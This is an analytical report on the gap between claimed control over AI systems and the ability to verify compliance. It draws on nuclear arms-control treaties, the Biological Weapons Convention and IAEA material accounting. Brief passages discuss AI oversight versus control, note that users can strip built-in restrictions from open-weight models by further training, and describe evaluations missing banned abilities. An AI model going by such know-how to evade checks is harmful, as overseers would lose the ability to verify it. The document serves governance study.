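# Claimed control over AI and the capacity to verify it

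## Claiming control of an AI system and verifying it

Governments, international bodies and the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) all claim some control over AI systems, through laws on what developers may build, agreements with each other, or policies on when they would hold a product back. Verification means finding out whether anyone follows these rules. The claim usually comes before the ability to verify it. A legislature can create a duty with one vote, but checking compliance may require trained staff, access to private premises, and instruments that nobody has built yet.

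A rule might require developers to notify the regulator before training a model with more than 10^26 operations. Current AI models are very large collections of numbers. During training, computers adjust these numbers repeatedly, using large amounts of data, until the model gives useful outputs. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), and regulators use it as a rough proxy for how capable a model will be. A threshold as high as 10^26, a one followed by 26 zeros, is meant to cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

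*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a rule proposed by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, would require companies to email the bureau every quarter if they were conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. They would also have to report any computing cluster above 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would reach the training threshold in 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days. The bureau expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies, according to *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data*, a memo by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

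The Bureau claims the authority, but it is badly placed to detect a breach. The developer knows about the run because its own engineers started it. If the developer rents its computers, the owner of the data centre can see which chips were busy and for how long, though perhaps not what they were computing. The Bureau sees only an email, if the developer sends one. To establish a breach by itself, it would have to learn that a run took place, who was behind it, and that it used more than 10^26 operations. Adding up the operations is difficult because, as Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance*, developers can train one model across several data centres, so an inspector has to work out whether computations at different sites and times belong together.

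### Terms

Declared control is what an institution says it may decide, forbid or require of an AI system or its developers. Verification capacity is what the institution can establish itself or through an independent party, given the access, skill, staff, time and instruments available. The verification gap is the part of declared control that this capacity does not cover. The prover is the party that must show it complied, and the verifier is the party that checks. Harack and colleagues use "prover" and "verifier" for states, but the terms fit companies equally well.

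The distinction between claiming control of an AI system and being able to verify it does not seem to have a settled name. Economists, sociologists and writers on AI governance each have a pair of terms for something close to it, and "gap" already has another use. *The politics of verification*, a 1985 chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), uses "gap" for the difference between what monitoring technology could do and what governments had the political will to do.

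Usage is also loose on monitoring, verification and enforcement. Harack and colleagues deliberately count monitoring and reporting as verification. Arms-control practice is fussier, and for good reason. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 briefing for the US Congress, divides a verification regime into treaty language, monitoring, analysis, evaluation and resolution. Monitoring collects data, by satellite, radar or on-site inspection. Analysts sort the data and compare sources. Political leaders then judge whether the resulting picture amounts to compliance, and they have to judge, because the treaty may be vague and some of the data will stay ambiguous. Resolution is the response to a suspected violation: a complaint, a change in one's own forces, or in the extreme an exit from the treaty. In what follows, monitoring means the collecting,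 verification means reaching a finding on compliance, and enforcement means acting on that finding. (The Service's "evaluation" is the political judgment. In AI an evaluation is a set of tests of what a model can do or tends to do, and the word has only that sense from here on.)

The US government assigns monitoring and verification to different offices. When a president sends a treaty to the Senate, the State Department prepares an assessment of verification, and the intelligence agencies will probably write a separate one on monitoring, as The Foreign Service Journal (2009) explains. Even with good monitoring, a government must still decide how much doubt to tolerate. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* recounts nuclear test-ban talks in which the two sides' inspection numbers were based on how much uncertainty each government would accept, and did not come from technical experts.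 The talks failed to produce a comprehensive ban, and the treaty that followed left out underground tests, the category that needed intrusive checks.

### Earlier versions of the idea

The closest relative comes from the economics of organisations. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model a principal (a boss, say) may choose one project or none, and an agent investigates the options and proposes one. The principal learns what every project is worth with probability $E$, and the agent does so with probability $e$. An informed principal picks her own favourite, worth $B$ to her. If only the agent is informed, she approves his proposal, because picking blindly could be worse. His favourite is worth $\alpha B$ to her on average, where $\alpha$,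 above 0 and at most 1, measures how far their interests agree. Her expected payoff is

$$u_P = E B + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g_P(E),$$

where $g_P(E)$ is the cost of her effort to learn.

The agent gets his way with probability $(1-E)e$. Suppose a regulator may veto any AI release but has the staff to understand only one in ten, while the developer always understands its own product. Then $E = 0.1$ and $e = 1$, and the developer in effect decides nine releases out of ten, even though the regulator's legal powers are the same as they would be at $E = 1$. Aghion and Tirole likewise argue that a principal with too many matters under her authority ends up endorsing many projects that are bad for her.

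Their distinction between hard and soft information also applies here. The recipient can check hard information without effort once she has it, but can treat soft information only as a suggestion. A developer's statement that a run used 8 × 10^25 operations is soft to a regulator that cannot inspect the records behind it. In the model, an agent whose interests diverge enough from the principal's may communicate less when she holds formal authority, for fear of what she will do once she is well informed. Adding legal powers to close the gap between claimed control and the capacity to verify it could therefore reduce the information on which verification depends.

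The model fits imperfectly because its principal always knows there is a decision to make. She may not understand the proposal, but she does receive it. A company that trains a large AI model in secret sends no proposal to anyone, so the regulator has nothing to approve, even as a formality.

The sociologist Mann (1984) draws a similar distinction in *The autonomous power of the state*. Despotic power is the range of actions a ruling elite can take without routine negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions across the whole territory. Roman and Chinese emperors had almost unlimited despotic power but rather little infrastructural power. An emperor could have someone executed at a word, but only if that person was within reach. Modern democracies are the reverse. Their leaders cannot simply expropriate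 an opponent, but the state taxes income at source and can call up records on nearly everyone.

Mann attributes the growth of infrastructural power to techniques such as literacy, standard weights and measures, and faster communication, and stresses that none of them belongs to the state alone. This matters for AI, where companies hold much of the technical expertise that a state would need to check AI systems. Despotic power differs from legal authority, since a democratic regulator acting under a statute that industry helped to negotiate can have wide declared control and hardly any despotic power. Infrastructural power is broader than the capacity to verify, because it includes carrying out decisions as well as gathering information. But Mann's claim that the two dimensions vary independently does apply to declared control and the capacity to verify it.

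*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) divides supervision of AI systems into control and oversight. Control is operational, happens before or during a system's use, and aims to prevent failures, for example through programmed limits or a person who can actually stop an action. Oversight happens afterwards or at the level of policy and management, and works through detection, repair and incentives. On these definitions, a duty to notify a regulator is oversight, even though the state's claim to impose it counts as declared control in the sense used here. Manheim and Homewood complain that regulatory texts, including the EU's AI Act, require "human oversight" without making clear what would count. Their own minimum is the ability to detect failures. In their view, saying that there is a human in the loop does not demonstrate meaningful supervision, and the developer has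 to argue that the arrangement is adequate to the specific risk.

### Four combinations of authority and capacity

Mann combined two dimensions of state power, despotic and infrastructural, to get four types of state: feudal (weak in both), imperial (strong only in despotic power), bureaucratic (strong only in infrastructural power) and authoritarian (strong in both). Declared control over an AI system and the capacity to verify it can be combined in the same way to give four cases.

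| | Little verification capacity | Substantial verification capacity |
|---|---|---|
| **Wide declared control** | A duty to report large training runs, with no means of finding unreported ones | The US–Russian New START treaty on nuclear arms, with inspections and satellites |
| **Little or no declared control** | A developer whose model anyone may download and alter | Evaluators who may test a model but may not suspend it |

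New START is an example of strong verification. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States and Russia exchanged over 1,700 notifications in the treaty's first eleven months. The United States carried out 16 inspections in Russia, and Russia carried out 17 in the United States. Each country also had satellites that it would have flown even without a treaty. Even so, the Service does not expect any such verification regime to remove all doubt about violations.

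An AI treaty signed now would probably fall in the top left cell. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computations if they adopted them today. They think states could do so after about five years of serious effort, which would move a treaty with the same limits one cell to the right.

Legislators are already being offered an example of the bottom right cell. Anthropic, a frontier developer, has been pitching a draft US bill under which independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess companies and their models. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* gives the details second-hand. Evaluators who find an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have 72 hours after completing the assessment to tell the Department. Neither the evaluators nor the Department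 could suspend a model themselves. The Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order, and the judge would know only what others bring to court. There are decent reasons to keep testers and judges apart, but the separation adds delay and a second opportunity for the facts to get lost.

The remaining cell contains developers that release a model's weights for anyone to run, without conditions. Manheim and Homewood observe that such a developer generally has no oversight of what others deploy, and that users can bypass built-in restrictions by training the model further. A licence that forbids certain uses would nominally move the developer up a row.

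### Where the gap arises

Most current debate is about states and developers. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which companies choose their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies get the power to verify what companies claim. The design relies on companies for their expertise, but that expertise also makes them hard to check. *United States* (Tam, November 2026), a lawyer's survey, finds mostly voluntary arrangements at the federal level and several bills that Congress has not passed. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028.

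A state that wants to verify another state's claims usually cannot compel it to cooperate. *Summary* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, proposes that international inspectors visit data centres to count chips and examine them for tampering. The method is simple and needs little new technology, but the government must let the inspectors in. A government that runs military or intelligence work on the same machines has a reason to refuse, even if it is keeping to the agreement.

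The third relation is between a developer and its own model. Nobody disputes the developer's authority to change, restrict or delete the model, but that authority does not mean it can verify how the model behaves, which it learns from evaluations and logs. Manheim and Homewood give the example of language models that write changes to complex software. Engineers can test the changes, but often even they do not understand the effects, so a person watching in real time adds little.

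These relations build on one another. Suppose a treaty bans models with some dangerous ability. A developer's evaluation misses the ability, and the developer reports a clean result to its government. The government passes the result on, and foreign inspectors confirm that the report matches the company's files. Nobody has lied, but the model still has the banned ability. Better inspection between the two governments would not have helped, because the error was in the developer's evaluation.

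### Obeyed but unverified

The verification gap depends on what the verifier could have found out, not on whether the prover complied. Suppose the Bureau of Industry and Security had its rule in force and received notices from twelve companies. Those may be the only companies with runs to report, or a thirteenth may have had a run and not reported it. The agency's forecast of at most 15 companies is too coarse to distinguish these cases. Without some other source of information, the agency couldn't tell which had happened, so the gap is equally large in both.

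A rule can also fail even when compliance is easy to verify. Harack and colleagues note that early twentieth-century naval agreements needed no cooperative inspections because governments thought it infeasible to hide a naval build-up. A government could still have violated an agreement openly, and the others would then have had to find a way to enforce it.

Claimed control and the capacity to verify it affect each other over time. The Foreign Service Journal warns that a government that wrongly believes an agreement has removed a threat is unlikely to develop other tools against it. A party that expects to escape detection also has more reason to cheat. A state that has kept every promise but cannot show it may find that its rivals refuse to bind themselves, because they cannot tell it apart from a state that cheats.

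## Which things a rule limits, and whether they can be checked

American and Soviet negotiators worried mainly about nuclear warheads, but they first limited launchers, because each side could count those without the other's help. A warhead fits in the back of a truck, while a missile silo takes months to dig and stays where it is. Over the next forty years, negotiators moved the limits closer to the warheads as each government let the other see more.

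### SALT I: launchers

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) between the United States and the Soviet Union ended in May 1972 with a treaty on missile defences and a five-year deal on offensive weapons, the *Interim Agreement* (1972). Neither country could start building more fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. The United States could have up to 710 missile launchers on 44 submarines and the Soviet Union up to 950 on 62, though each could reach its ceiling only by retiring older launchers. To check compliance, each side relied on its own "national technical means", in practice mostly satellites. Both promised not to interfere with the other's means or deliberately hide anything from them.

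In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers, with inspectors on the ground. The Soviet Union refused the inspectors, and American officials privately doubted they could accept Soviet inspectors themselves. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* describes intensive research into verifying an agreement without entering the other side's territory. By 1972 satellites could photograph launchers reliably but could not show the missiles inside them, so negotiators limited launchers.

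But one launcher may hold one warhead or ten. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the United States was by then concentrating on missiles with several independently aimed warheads, which the agreement did not restrict. For the time of the next treaty, an inventory from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) lists 450 Minuteman II missiles with 450 warheads, 500 Minuteman III missiles with 1,500, and 192 Poseidon submarine missiles with 1,920, a total of 1,142 missiles and 3,870 warheads.

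Even the launcher limit left some questions unsettled. The American delegation wanted to ban mobile land-based launchers, which satellites would struggle to track, but it dropped the demand to get a deal and left only a statement of its own view. The two sides never agreed on what a "heavy" missile was. They also argued about structures that both could see, because photographs don't settle what a structure is for. *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank critical of Soviet compliance, lists new Soviet silos among the alleged breaches. The defence was that these were launch control centres.

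### START I: warheads by type of missile

The START I treaty of July 1991 limited warheads without requiring anyone to count them one by one. The text, in the US Department of State's *START Treaty*, allowed each side 1,600 deployed missiles and heavy bombers and 6,000 warheads "attributed" to them. Each existing type of missile had an agreed number of warheads, and the total was calculated by multiplying that number by the number of missiles deployed, regardless of how many warheads each missile actually carried.

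For a new type of missile, the number was the most warheads that its owner had ever flight-tested on it. A test counted even if the missile only went through the motions of releasing a warhead without letting one go. The negotiators also blocked an obvious trick, which was to test a big missile with one small warhead and add the rest later. If $T$ is the weight the missile can throw and $w$ the weight of the lightest warhead tested on it, the attributed number $n$ for most new types had to satisfy

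$$n \ge \left\lfloor \frac{0.4\,T}{w} \right\rfloor .$$

A missile that could throw 2,600 kg and was tested with a single 200 kg warhead would count as at least five warheads, since $0.4 \times 2600 / 200 = 5.2$.

The same thinking went into deciding when a weapon began to count. A silo counted once builders had finished digging and poured the concrete, or twelve months after digging began, whichever came first. A submarine's launchers counted from when the submarine first entered the water, and a bomber from when its airframe left the assembly building. An outsider has some chance of seeing each of these events. A government that wanted credit for carrying fewer warheads on a missile had to do more than promise. If it cut the number by more than two, it had to destroy the platform that held them and fit a new one.

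The counting rules were more lenient for bombers. The first 150 American bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads each, and any beyond 150 counted as the number they were equipped to carry. FAS lists 189 such B-52s and 1,968 attributed warheads, which fits $150 \times 10 + 39 \times 12$. If all 189 had counted as twelve, the total would have been 2,268. A further 290 B-52s, which had no cruise missiles, counted as one warhead each, even if they carried several bombs.

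### New START: warheads by inspection

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, came closest to limiting warheads directly. Its text, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, set three limits: 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* confirms that the warhead count for missiles was the number they actually carried. Neither government could count those warheads by satellite, so each had to let the other's inspectors check.

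Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. Ten were "Type One" visits to missile, submarine and air bases, where inspectors compared declared numbers with what they found, including the number of warheads on a missile they had picked. The host could cover the warheads so that inspectors could count them without learning their design. The other eight were "Type Two" visits, mostly to storage, repair and similar sites, to check weapons that were not deployed and confirm that others had been converted or destroyed.

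For heavy bombers the negotiators kept a fiction. Each counted as one warhead. Suppose a country has 640 missiles carrying 1,490 warheads, plus 60 bombers, of which 44 are B-52s and 16 are B-2s. The treaty count is

$$1490 + 60 = 1550,$$

exactly at the limit. A B-52 can carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles and a B-2 up to 16 bombs. With every bomber full, the real number is

$$1490 + (44 \times 20) + (16 \times 16) = 2626.$$

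On an ordinary day, however, neither country keeps its bombers loaded, so the real number is 1,490 and the treaty count is 60 too high. New Paradigms Forum's *The "New START" Agreement* used the bomber rule to argue that the treaty might not force any cut in operational warheads. That is a fair complaint about the advertised reduction, but counting one warhead per bomber is easier to defend as a verification rule, because inspectors don't have to establish how many weapons a plane would carry in a war.

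Counting rules can also produce totals that are too high. According to the Arms Control Association, the START I tally for January 2000 still showed 526 warheads on missiles and bombers in Ukraine, although all of Ukraine's warheads had already gone to Russia. The warheads remained in the tally until the missiles and aircraft were destroyed, which other governments could confirm more easily than the absence of warheads on a missile.

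| Agreement | Limited quantity | How the parties established the number | What the number missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | Missile launchers | Each side's own satellites | Warheads per missile |
| START I (1991) | Missiles, bombers, attributed warheads | Agreed number for each type | The real load of a given missile or bomber |
| New START (2010) | Missiles, bombers, launchers, warheads | Declarations, satellites, inspections | Weapons that bombers could carry |

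New START allowed one extension of at most five years. The United States and Russia used all five in February 2021, as CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* recounts, so the treaty had to end in February 2026. Both sides had paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and they never resumed them. Russia barred American inspectors in August 2022. In February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty, including data exchanges, but promised to stay within the limits. The United States then withheld its own data. The State Department could not determine whether Russia had kept below 1,550 warheads throughout 2022, because Russia was close to the limit and there had been no inspections.

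The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor in place. Russia had offered to keep to its limits for one more year, but without inspections. Satellites can still count silos, submarines and bombers fairly well, but not the warheads inside a missile, so the verification gap has reopened mostly for the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. The treaty's promises not to interfere with satellites or hide weapons from them also lapsed.

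### How much verification is enough

None of these arrangements could catch every breach, and their defenders did not claim otherwise. The Nixon and Carter administrations asked for "adequate" verification, while the Reagan administration preferred the stricter-sounding "effective". Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, gave the best-known definition when the Senate considered the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1988. He called verification effective if the United States would detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the other side the benefit.

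Some arithmetic shows why this standard is so much easier to meet than certainty. Suppose a country has 400 missiles and inspectors open ten in a year, each picked at random. If the country has secretly overloaded $m$ of them, the chance that inspectors find at least one is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{m}{400}\right)^{10}.$$

With one overloaded missile the chance is about 2.5 per cent. With a hundred it is about 94 per cent. Inspectors will almost certainly miss the small cheat, but it hardly changes the military balance. They will probably find the large one. (The sum assumes that the host cannot swap missiles before the inspectors reach them, and that it has declared all 400. The second assumption is the harder one to check.)

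What counts as significant depends on the limit. Fifty extra warheads matter little when two countries have 1,550 each, but a great deal under a total ban. Nitze's standard also includes a response, which inspectors cannot provide. The INF Treaty's inspections ended in 2001, ten years after the two sides had destroyed their missiles. In 2014 the United States used its own intelligence to publicly accuse Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, but it did not leave the treaty until 2019. NIPP (2026), a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is typically reluctant to act on violations and keeps to agreements long after opponents have stopped. The five-year delay lends that some support, although the United States spent part of it trying to bring Russia back into compliance.

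### When inspection is itself a threat

States rarely accept inspections, despite their apparent benefits. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of cheating cannot fully explain this, since a state can always prove its compliance by letting inspectors go everywhere. But that much access would also show inspectors which sites to target in an attack.

In their model state B may arm in secret and state A watches. Arming costs B an amount $k$ and succeeds in a given period with probability $\lambda$. If it has not yet succeeded, A detects the attempt with probability $\tau$. A deal saves both sides the cost of an arms race or a war, and $S$ is the value of that saving. $G$ is how much better off B would be newly armed than caught and punished, and $\delta$, which is below 1, is the weight both sides give to the next period. B can be trusted to comply only if

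$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \delta\lambda G - k .$$

The left side is the most that A can offer B for complying, multiplied by the chance that B loses it by cheating. B loses it if A detects the attempt, or if the arming succeeds and so becomes public. The right side is the temptation to cheat. The deal holds if $\tau$ is high enough, and the minimum, $\tau_{\min}$, rises when arming is quick or the payoff from it is large.

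If satellites and spies already reach $\tau_{\min}$, the two sides can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, with no inspections. Otherwise B has to open up, and here the second constraint appears. The more B reveals, the better A would do in a war or an arms race. Above some level, $\tau_{\max}$, A would rather use what it has learned than keep the agreement, and B knows it. An open deal therefore needs

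$$\tau_{\min} \le \tau \le \tau_{\max},$$

and if $\tau_{\min}$ is higher than $\tau_{\max}$ there is no level of inspection that suits both. Without the security problem, on the other hand, some deal would always be available in the model, however tempting it was to cheat.

Iraq is their starkest case. By 1996 it had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes, but it kept obstructing inspectors. It obstructed them most at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that had hidden the programmes. That office also ran his personal security, at a time when the United States was trying to have him overthrown. American officials mostly read the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Between the world wars, limits on armies and air forces failed for a milder version of the same reason. The British Admiralty did not want inspectors to discover how low its stocks had fallen.

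The argument fits the treaties that succeeded. SALT I was agreed, and satellites were enough to verify it. The INF Treaty is a better test because the same two governments failed first and succeeded later. Its missiles moved on trucks, so satellites could not verify the limits alone. In the talks of 1980–83 the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same access to American factories. American officials nicknamed the idea the "Fruit Loops" proposal because they imagined Soviet inspectors turning up at a cereal plant.

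For the second round, American engineers found a way to check less. The Soviet factory that had made the banned SS-20 missile still made the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two missiles had the same first stage but different second stages. An X-ray sensor at the factory gate could measure the second stage through the closed canister, so inspectors learned which missile was leaving and little else. Soviet leaders also changed their minds and came to suspect that their generals were hiding disorganisation rather than secrets.

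New START, which Coe and Vaynman did not examine, also limited inspectors to a fixed number of visits and to declared sites, and allowed warheads to be covered. Its breakdown also fits their argument. When Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023, he complained that the West was helping Ukraine strike Russian strategic air bases and also wanted to inspect them. The inspection rules hadn't changed since 2010, but information about those bases had become much more dangerous to give away. Putin had other reasons to suspend a treaty with the main supplier of Ukraine's weapons, so this is suggestive at best.

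Coe and Vaynman have to infer the severity of the trade-off from what officials said and believed, because nobody can measure it directly. In the INF case, those beliefs changed just as Soviet leaders had come to want a deal for other reasons, and it is hard to tell which came first. The comparison between 1964 and 1972 has a similar problem. Satellites improved in those years, but a freeze in 1964 would also have locked the Soviet Union into having fewer weapons than the United States, and by 1972 it had largely caught up.

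Other scholars put politics first. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, says that governments have sought advantage as well as disarmament and stability, often in the same agreement. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, sees superpower arms control as one tool for containing challenges to the two superpowers' dominance. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, accepts that verification exposes a state to espionage but asks first why adversaries negotiate. These explanations are mostly compatible with the trade-off, because politics determines whether two governments want a deal and the trade-off limits which deals they can reach.

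Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspector could ease the problem by reporting only whether a state complied. But the inspector has to be trustworthy, and the CIA reportedly penetrated the UN inspection teams in Iraq. Another option, which they mention in a footnote, was for the powers to ban all motor vehicles between the wars, including civilian ones. Military vehicles would then have been easy to spot, but the economy would have had to do without motor vehicles. Less extreme versions of this are common. A regulator that cannot identify the dangerous cases may restrict a wider class that it can identify, including harmless cases. Limits on training compute work this way in AI.

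### A ban without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, prohibits developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons without a binding system for verifying compliance. It opened for signature in 1972, the year of SALT I, and has 189 member states. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026), the treaty relies on states' good faith and on voluntary annual declarations about their civilian biological work. Nuclear safeguards and the later chemical weapons treaty both have inspectors.

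A limit like SALT's was hardly possible for biological weapons, because they have no equivalent of a missile silo. A fermenter used to make vaccines can also grow anthrax, and a state can destroy a culture and regrow it. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the required level of transparency, $\tau_{\min}$, is high, and reaching it requires inspections inside military laboratories and pharmaceutical plants.

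The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official text. After signing, it greatly expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat that employed tens of thousands of people at its height. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. The United States suspected the truth but had no right to send inspectors. A scientist who defected in 1989 provided better evidence, and Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

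Negotiators began work on an inspection protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention in 1995, and by 2001 they had a draft with mandatory declarations, visits to facilities and investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected it that July. Its delegation said that the protocol would not improve the ability to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The United States had also declined to pursue routine inspections in 1991, even as the Soviet programme was coming to light, chiefly to protect its own biodefence work.

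Talks resumed in 2022 with a working group on strengthening the convention. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), the group held the ninth of its ten sessions in August 2026 and had five negotiating days left to finish its report. Compliance and verification is one of its seven subjects. Delegates made the most progress on a mechanism for reviewing new science, while transfers of materials and technology remained deeply contested. Anything they agree on goes to a review conference in 2027. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, wants new measures to also cover AI-enabled threats and attacks on agriculture and materiel.

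### Whether to make a rule before anyone can check it

The first argument against such rules is that they can give false assurance. The Soviet programme grew for more than a decade under a treaty that officially prohibited it. It is less clear how much harm the treaty itself did. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, so trust in Soviet promises was not its reason for giving them up. It may have paid less attention to the danger because of the treaty, but that is hard to show.

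A second objection is that an uncheckable rule penalises whoever obeys it. The size of the penalty depends on what they give up. The United States lost little by giving up germ weapons, because it had concluded that it did not need them while it had nuclear ones. An AI developer would lose more if it gave up its best model while a competitor secretly finished a similar one.

Parties that comply also have trouble proving it. In April 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, accused the United States and NATO of breaking the convention through more than 300 laboratories around the world. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that he offered no documentary evidence. Russia had taken a similar complaint to the UN Security Council in 2022, which voted down its request for an investigation. Without an inspectorate that both sides accept, such an accusation is easy to make and the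 accused cannot disprove it. Iraq suffered far more from being unable to prove that it had no weapons, although it had caused much of the suspicion by hiding them earlier.

A ban still changes what a violator can do with the weapon. The Soviet Union had to hide its programme, so it couldn't use the weapons to deter anyone. No government today claims a right to biological weapons. A ban also gives people grounds to act when evidence turns up by accident. After Sverdlovsk, and again after the defection, other governments could demand that the Soviet Union explain a breach of law. Without the convention, it could have replied that its weapons were its own affair. Governments can also make violations a crime at home and prosecute their own citizens, which requires no foreign inspectors.

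The weakest of the usual arguments is that making the rule first creates pressure to build the means of checking it. The Biological Weapons Convention counts against this argument, since it still has no verification system after more than fifty years. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty counts in its favour. It opened for signature in 1996 and has never entered into force, yet the organisation set up to prepare for it runs a network of some 300 monitoring stations to detect explosions. The test-ban signatories created that organisation and paid for the stations, while the biological treaty came with no comparable body or budget. Nuclear tests are also easier to detect, because an underground explosion produces seismic waves that can be measured in other countries, while growing a biological agent in a fermenter produces no such signal.

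On this evidence, an uncheckable rule is worth making when it is easy to obey, when breaches tend to come to light in other ways, and when nobody relaxes other defences because of it. These conditions can be hard to meet in AI. A ban on models with some dangerous ability would resemble the biological convention, because the ability can't be seen from outside a data centre and developers may lose a lot by abstaining. A duty to report large training runs is much less demanding, so an honest company loses little by obeying, even if the regulator can't yet detect a company that fails to report.

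Legislators could adapt a compromise from SALT I, whose negotiators limited what they could count, wrote down some of what they had failed to settle, and set the agreement to last five years. An AI reporting law could have a similar term, and the regulator could be required to show, before renewal, that it can find a large run that nobody reported. Unreported runs might still go undetected in the meantime, but the regulator would have a deadline for becoming able to find them.

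## Declarations, and how inspectors look for what was not declared

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the longest experience of looking for what governments failed to declare. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and each signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement that lets the agency check. The agreement covers all nuclear material in peaceful use in the country, including any the government has not declared. Until the early 1990s, though, the agency mostly checked what governments had declared.

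### From declaration to conclusion

The process starts with a declaration, the state's own statement of what nuclear material it has, where, and in what form. The state also sends the agency the design of each plant, so that inspectors can work out where material might leave the building. The plant's operator then keeps a ledger of what comes in and what goes out. Usually once a year, staff measure what is actually there. The difference between the ledger and the measurement is called material unaccounted for, or MUF:

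$$\text{MUF} = B + I - O - E,$$

where $B$ is the stock at the beginning, $I$ what came in, $O$ what went out and $E$ the measured stock at the end. A store that begins with 100 kg, receives 40 and ships 30 should hold 110. If staff measure 109, the MUF is 1 kg.

Inspectors compare the ledger with the state's reports, count items and measure a sample of them. With seals and cameras, they don't have to repeat all this at every visit. If the seal on a container is intact, the contents have presumably not changed since someone last measured them, and a camera over a fuel pond records whether anyone has moved a cask. Once a year the agency's staff combine the results and draw a conclusion for each state. According to the IAEA (2025), it carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities in 2024.

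How closely inspectors look depends on the material. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb, allowing for material lost in the process. The timeliness goals in the glossary's 2001 edition set how soon inspectors should notice if that much disappears at once.

| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
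|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Fresh uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The goals roughly follow the time a well-prepared state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb. The agency estimates that this would take one to three months with spent fuel and seven to ten days with plutonium that is already metal. A state with plutonium metal could therefore, in principle, finish the parts before the month was up.

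The agency also chooses a detection probability, the chance that inspectors find a given violation if they inspect. For material accounting it used two levels in 2001, 90 per cent ("high") and 20 per cent ("low"). It usually keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent or less, because staff have to investigate every alarm.

### The limit of accounting

Japan's plant at Rokkasho is designed to separate about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year from spent fuel. The plutonium runs through pipes and tanks in solution, so nobody can count it in units as they could fuel rods or AI chips. A 1 per cent measurement error would be about 80 kg a year, or ten significant quantities of 8 kg each.

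The effect on the detection probability is drastic. Treat the 80 kg as one standard deviation, so that with nothing missing the yearly MUF scatters around zero by about that much. To limit false alarms to 5 per cent, inspectors can raise the alarm only when the MUF exceeds $1.645 \times 80 \approx 132$ kg. If the operator removes 8 kg, the chance of an alarm is

$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{132 - 8}{80}\right) \approx 6\%,$$

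where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The alarm goes off 5 per cent of the time when nobody has taken anything and 6 per cent of the time when somebody has taken enough for a bomb. A 90 per cent chance of detection would require a theft of about 234 kg.

Balancing the books every month helps detect a sudden theft. The monthly flow is 667 kg and the error 6.7 kg, so an 8 kg removal would set off an alarm about one time in three. But if an operator takes two-thirds of a kilogram each month, the chance of an alarm falls back to 6 per cent in each test. The agency calls this "diversion into MUF" and lists it among the standard ways of hiding a theft.

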